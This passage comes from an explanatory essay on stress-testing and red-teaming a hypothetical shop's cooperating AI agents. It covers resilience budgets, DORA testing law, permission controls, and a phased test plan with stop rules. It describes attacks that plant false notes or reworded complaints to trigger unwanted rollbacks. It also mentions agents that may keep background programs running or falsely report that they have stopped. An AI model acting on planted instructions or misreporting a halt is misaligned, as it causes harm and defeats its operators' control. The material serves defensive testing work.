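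### Scheduling tests on shared systems

Two teams can each run a safe test and cause an outage together. In her other VentureBeat article, Patil proposes a resilience budget to prevent this. The budget is a constantly updated estimate of how much more stress a system can take before it misses its service targets. It draws on four live signals:

- how fast the system is using up the amount of failure that its targets allow
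- whether the slowest 1% of responses are getting slower
- how full shared dependencies are, such as a pool of database connections
- changes in what users do, such as abandoning their sessions

Every experiment and every agent action uses some of the budget, because restarting a service stresses a system even when it isn't part of a test. Patil wants a shared record of this use. When the budget falls below a set level, agents have to wait or ask a human.

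Suppose the shop's pool has 100 connections and customers are using 60. A fault-injection test needs 25 more. On the same afternoon, the red team opens enough shopping sessions to use another 25. Either test alone would leave 15 connections free, but the two together require 110. If the shop kept a shared record of reservations and required at least 10 connections to stay free, the first team could reserve its 25 and the second would have to wait.

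Scheduling also helps teams trace a failure to the test that caused it. If checkouts fail while two unrelated tests are running, neither team can tell whether its own test was responsible. A planned combination of a fault and an attack avoids this problem because the testers also run each one separately.

A dedicated test copy of the shop still needs a schedule. If the copy and the live shop use the same account with a model provider, an attack on the copy could use up the shared quota and leave the real agents unable to work. The copy needs its own quota and spending cap. A schedule may warn staff the red team hopes to surprise, so one coordinator could reserve the capacity under a neutral name.

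Patil doesn't explain how to combine the four signals into one number. She says she is developing the model through research with engineers at companies including Intuit and GPTZero, but she reports no trial of it. A company could start with a simpler method and watch whichever shared resource is closest to running out. This would help prevent overload but not theft, because copying customer records may use very little capacity.

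Attackers could also exploit the floor by opening enough shopping sessions to keep the pool nearly full, which might stop the deployment agent from releasing an urgent security fix. A red team should try this on any system that adopts the rule, and check that the agent calls a human who can release the fix.

### A precedent in European financial law

The European Union already requires both general and adversarial testing in finance under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation that covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, these firms must be able to withstand and recover from computer failures and attacks.

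DORA's broader duty is general testing. Article 24(1), reproduced in Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation*, requires every covered firm except microenterprises to maintain a testing programme as part of its risk management. Article 24(6) requires appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical or important functions, according to Cyberday's *DORA Article 24*.

Fewer firms have to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a form of red teaming that imitates real attackers' methods. Article 26(1), quoted in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, limits the requirement to firms chosen through the law's selection process, although the EUR-Lex summary suggests it applies to every firm above the smallest size. The selected firms must test at least every three years, unless a regulator changes the frequency. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical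 or important functions and run on live production systems.

FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, confirms that only selected firms have this duty. A firm that uses its own testers must hire outsiders for every third test, so one that tests every three years could go nine years between external tests. Banks that EU rules class as significant must always use outsiders.

DORA was not written for AI agents, but it offers a precedent for the structure of Patil's matrix, in which many systems need general tests and some also need red-team tests. DORA requires red-team tests of selected firms, while Patil's matrix requires them for any orchestrated group of agents that shares resources. A company could also be selective, reserving full red-team exercises for agents that could do serious harm and exempting, for example, a group of three programming assistants that review small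 changes.

The three-year interval would be too long for most agents, whose instructions and models can change several times a month. Patil's rule of retesting after any meaningful change suits them better. DORA also shows only that lawmakers considered both kinds of testing worthwhile, not that the red teams prevent failures.

### Whether a finished system is too late to attack

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testing something already built misses the purpose of red teaming. Military planners developed the practice to challenge assumptions before they committed to a plan, and Majumdar and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. They propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

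At inception, the red team would ask whether the shop needs an AI agent to remove idle machines, since a simple program with fixed rules might be enough. At the design stage, someone looking at a diagram could ask why an agent that only writes reports has a credential that can restart production. Finding the flaw this way might take an hour, whereas confirming it by attacking the finished system could take days.

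The objection is a good reason to start earlier, but some weaknesses appear only once the agents are running. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, Ash adopted an outside rulebook. A design review also cannot show whether a particular model will obey a particular note, so the testers have to try it and repeat the test when the model changes.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend pairing red teaming with ordinary testing and continuing both after launch, because testing beforehand cannot anticipate every problem. Their last stage, retirement, is easy to forget. If the shop retires its cost-cutting agent but leaves the agent's credential active and its old notes in the store, an attacker can still use them.

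### Removing the sharing instead

A company might do better to spend the money on removing the danger. If the monitoring agent has no permission to restart production, no wording in a complaint form can make it do so. A red team can only report that the agent refused the wordings the team tried.

Paduraru and colleagues describe limits of this kind. Each agent has a list of services it may use, with permitted operations, value ranges and rates. Software outside the model checks every proposed action, then allows it, changes it or blocks it. If an agent tries to roll back a release, for example, the software might change the action to a request for human approval. The model cannot override the decision with a persuasive argument.

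The objection is right about flaws that engineers already know about. If separate credentials take two days to set up and a red-team exercise takes ten, the shop should start with the credentials. It should also fix the race for database connections first, since another test would only confirm it.

Some sharing is harder to remove because the agents need it to do their work. The deployment agent must learn about bad releases from somewhere and be able to roll them back. A permission check cannot distinguish a justified rollback from one an attacker wants if both use the same command on the same service. Human approval helps only if the approver sees more than the false note.

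Separating agents also has drawbacks. In *Agents of Chaos*, a common channel let Doug warn Mira. Paliskara and colleagues found that teams with a shared budget did worse without messages. Giving each of a shop's three agents a private notes store would stop one planted note from reaching them all, but it would also stop genuine warnings.

The limits need testing too, because an engineer may leave a service off the list or set a range too wide. Paduraru and colleagues suggest running the same tasks with no outside controls, then with the software that checks actions, then with individual permissions as well. Some further runs apply stricter review to actions from agents that have recently broken rules. If unwanted rollbacks fell from 18 in 40 runs to 3 when the shop added human approval, the engineers would know roughly how much the approval helped. The red team could then concentrate on the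 three remaining rollbacks.

### An illustrative plan for the shop

The following plan is an example, and another company might reasonably choose different numbers. It assumes that the shop has already given each agent its own credential and removed the race for database connections. Engineers build a separate copy of the system with the same agents, instructions and tools, but with invented customers, a payment service that charges nobody, its own model quota and a spending cap.

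Before the first run, the shop agrees on what counts as harm:

- an agent rolls back or restarts a service without good reason
- fewer than 95% of checkouts succeed over any five minutes
- customer records leave the system
- an agent completes an action outside its job
- spending passes the cap

| Step | Faults | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design review, one day | None | Two people who did not build the system trace every route from a customer to production |
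| Single tool degradation | Slow rollback service; failed notes store; model rate limit | A program sends known prompt injections to one agent at a time |
| Context poisoning | Missing readings; month-old notes; contradictory notes | An attacking model rewords complaints until one misleads an agent or time runs out |
| Multi-agent interference | A small connection pool; incompatible orders to two agents | A program controls the monitoring agent and sends false messages to the others |
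| Composite failure | Slow tools, missing readings and a small pool, with all three agents running | Saved attacks from the earlier steps |
| Full red team, ten days | None at first, then whichever fault disables the check that stopped an attack | People start with a customer's access, then get control of the monitoring agent after five days |
| Pilot, one month | Brief, mild faults at quiet times | Saved attacks that cannot harm customers |

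The pass rules for faults and attacks have to differ. In each of the first three phases, the shop runs every fault 59 times without an attack. If no harm occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 5%, at 95% confidence. Patil wants stricter criteria for composite failure, so that phase requires 299 clean runs, which lowers the limit to just under 1%. The eight separate faults and the composite one take 771 runs in all, or about 26 hours at ten minutes a run with five copies of the system working at once.

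Each agent's deviation score must also stay below the threshold for the phase. Because the score can miss serious harm, a failure on the shop's own list still counts even when the score is low.

If an automated attack during the phases causes a harm on the list, the engineers repair the weakness, repeat the attack with new wordings and run the affected fault tests again before they continue. A planted note that no agent acts on counts as a weakness to repair, but does not by itself stop the programme.

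The shop passes the full red-team exercise if the attackers cause none of the listed harms, or if they cause one but fail to repeat it after the repairs. The testers' report describes the attempts but gives no probability of a future attack. For the false note and the degraded feed, the team runs each of the four conditions 40 times.

#### When to stop a test

Any tester or engineer can stop a run, and must do so in these cases:

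- traffic from the test reaches the live shop or another company
- real customer data appears in the copy
- spending reaches 80% of the cap
- a resource that the copy shares with other systems falls below its agreed floor
- the logs stop recording

The first condition matters because supposedly isolated OpenAI agents attacked a real company in July 2026. To stop a run, the engineer disables the agents' credentials and cuts the copy's network connection. Asking the agents to stop would be unreliable because an agent may have started background programs or may report that it has stopped when it hasn't. After an emergency stop, the team finds the cause before it starts another run.

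#### When to test again

Patil recommends repeating only the phases that a change affects. Reid and colleagues point out that a new tool or different wording in the instructions effectively creates a different agent. Taken literally, their point would mean repeating everything after every small edit, which few companies could afford. The shop compromises by repeating the cheap automated tests often and the full exercise only after larger changes.

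| Change | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|
| New wording in an agent's instructions | The first two phases for that agent, and all saved attacks |
| A new tool or permission | All four phases, plus two days of red teaming if it can change production |
| A new model | All four phases, all saved attacks and two days of red teaming |
| A new agent or shared resource | The whole plan, starting with the design review |
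| A repair after a successful attack | That attack with new wordings, and any phase the repair affects |
| Three months without a major change | All saved attacks, after a review of recent incidents |

The quarterly review follows AWS's advice to add failures from production to the tests. For the saved attacks, Paduraru and colleagues recommend keeping the random settings, the tools' responses and the schedule of faults, so that engineers can reproduce a failure exactly. If a new model calls different tools, the saved responses no longer fit and the shop has to run the attack against the working copy.

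The shop also counts how many tasks passed before a change and fail after it. If 200 tasks used to pass and 6 of them now fail, the regression rate is 3%. The engineers should look at the six tasks before accepting the rate, because five spelling mistakes in reports and one unwanted rollback would give the same rate as six spelling mistakes.
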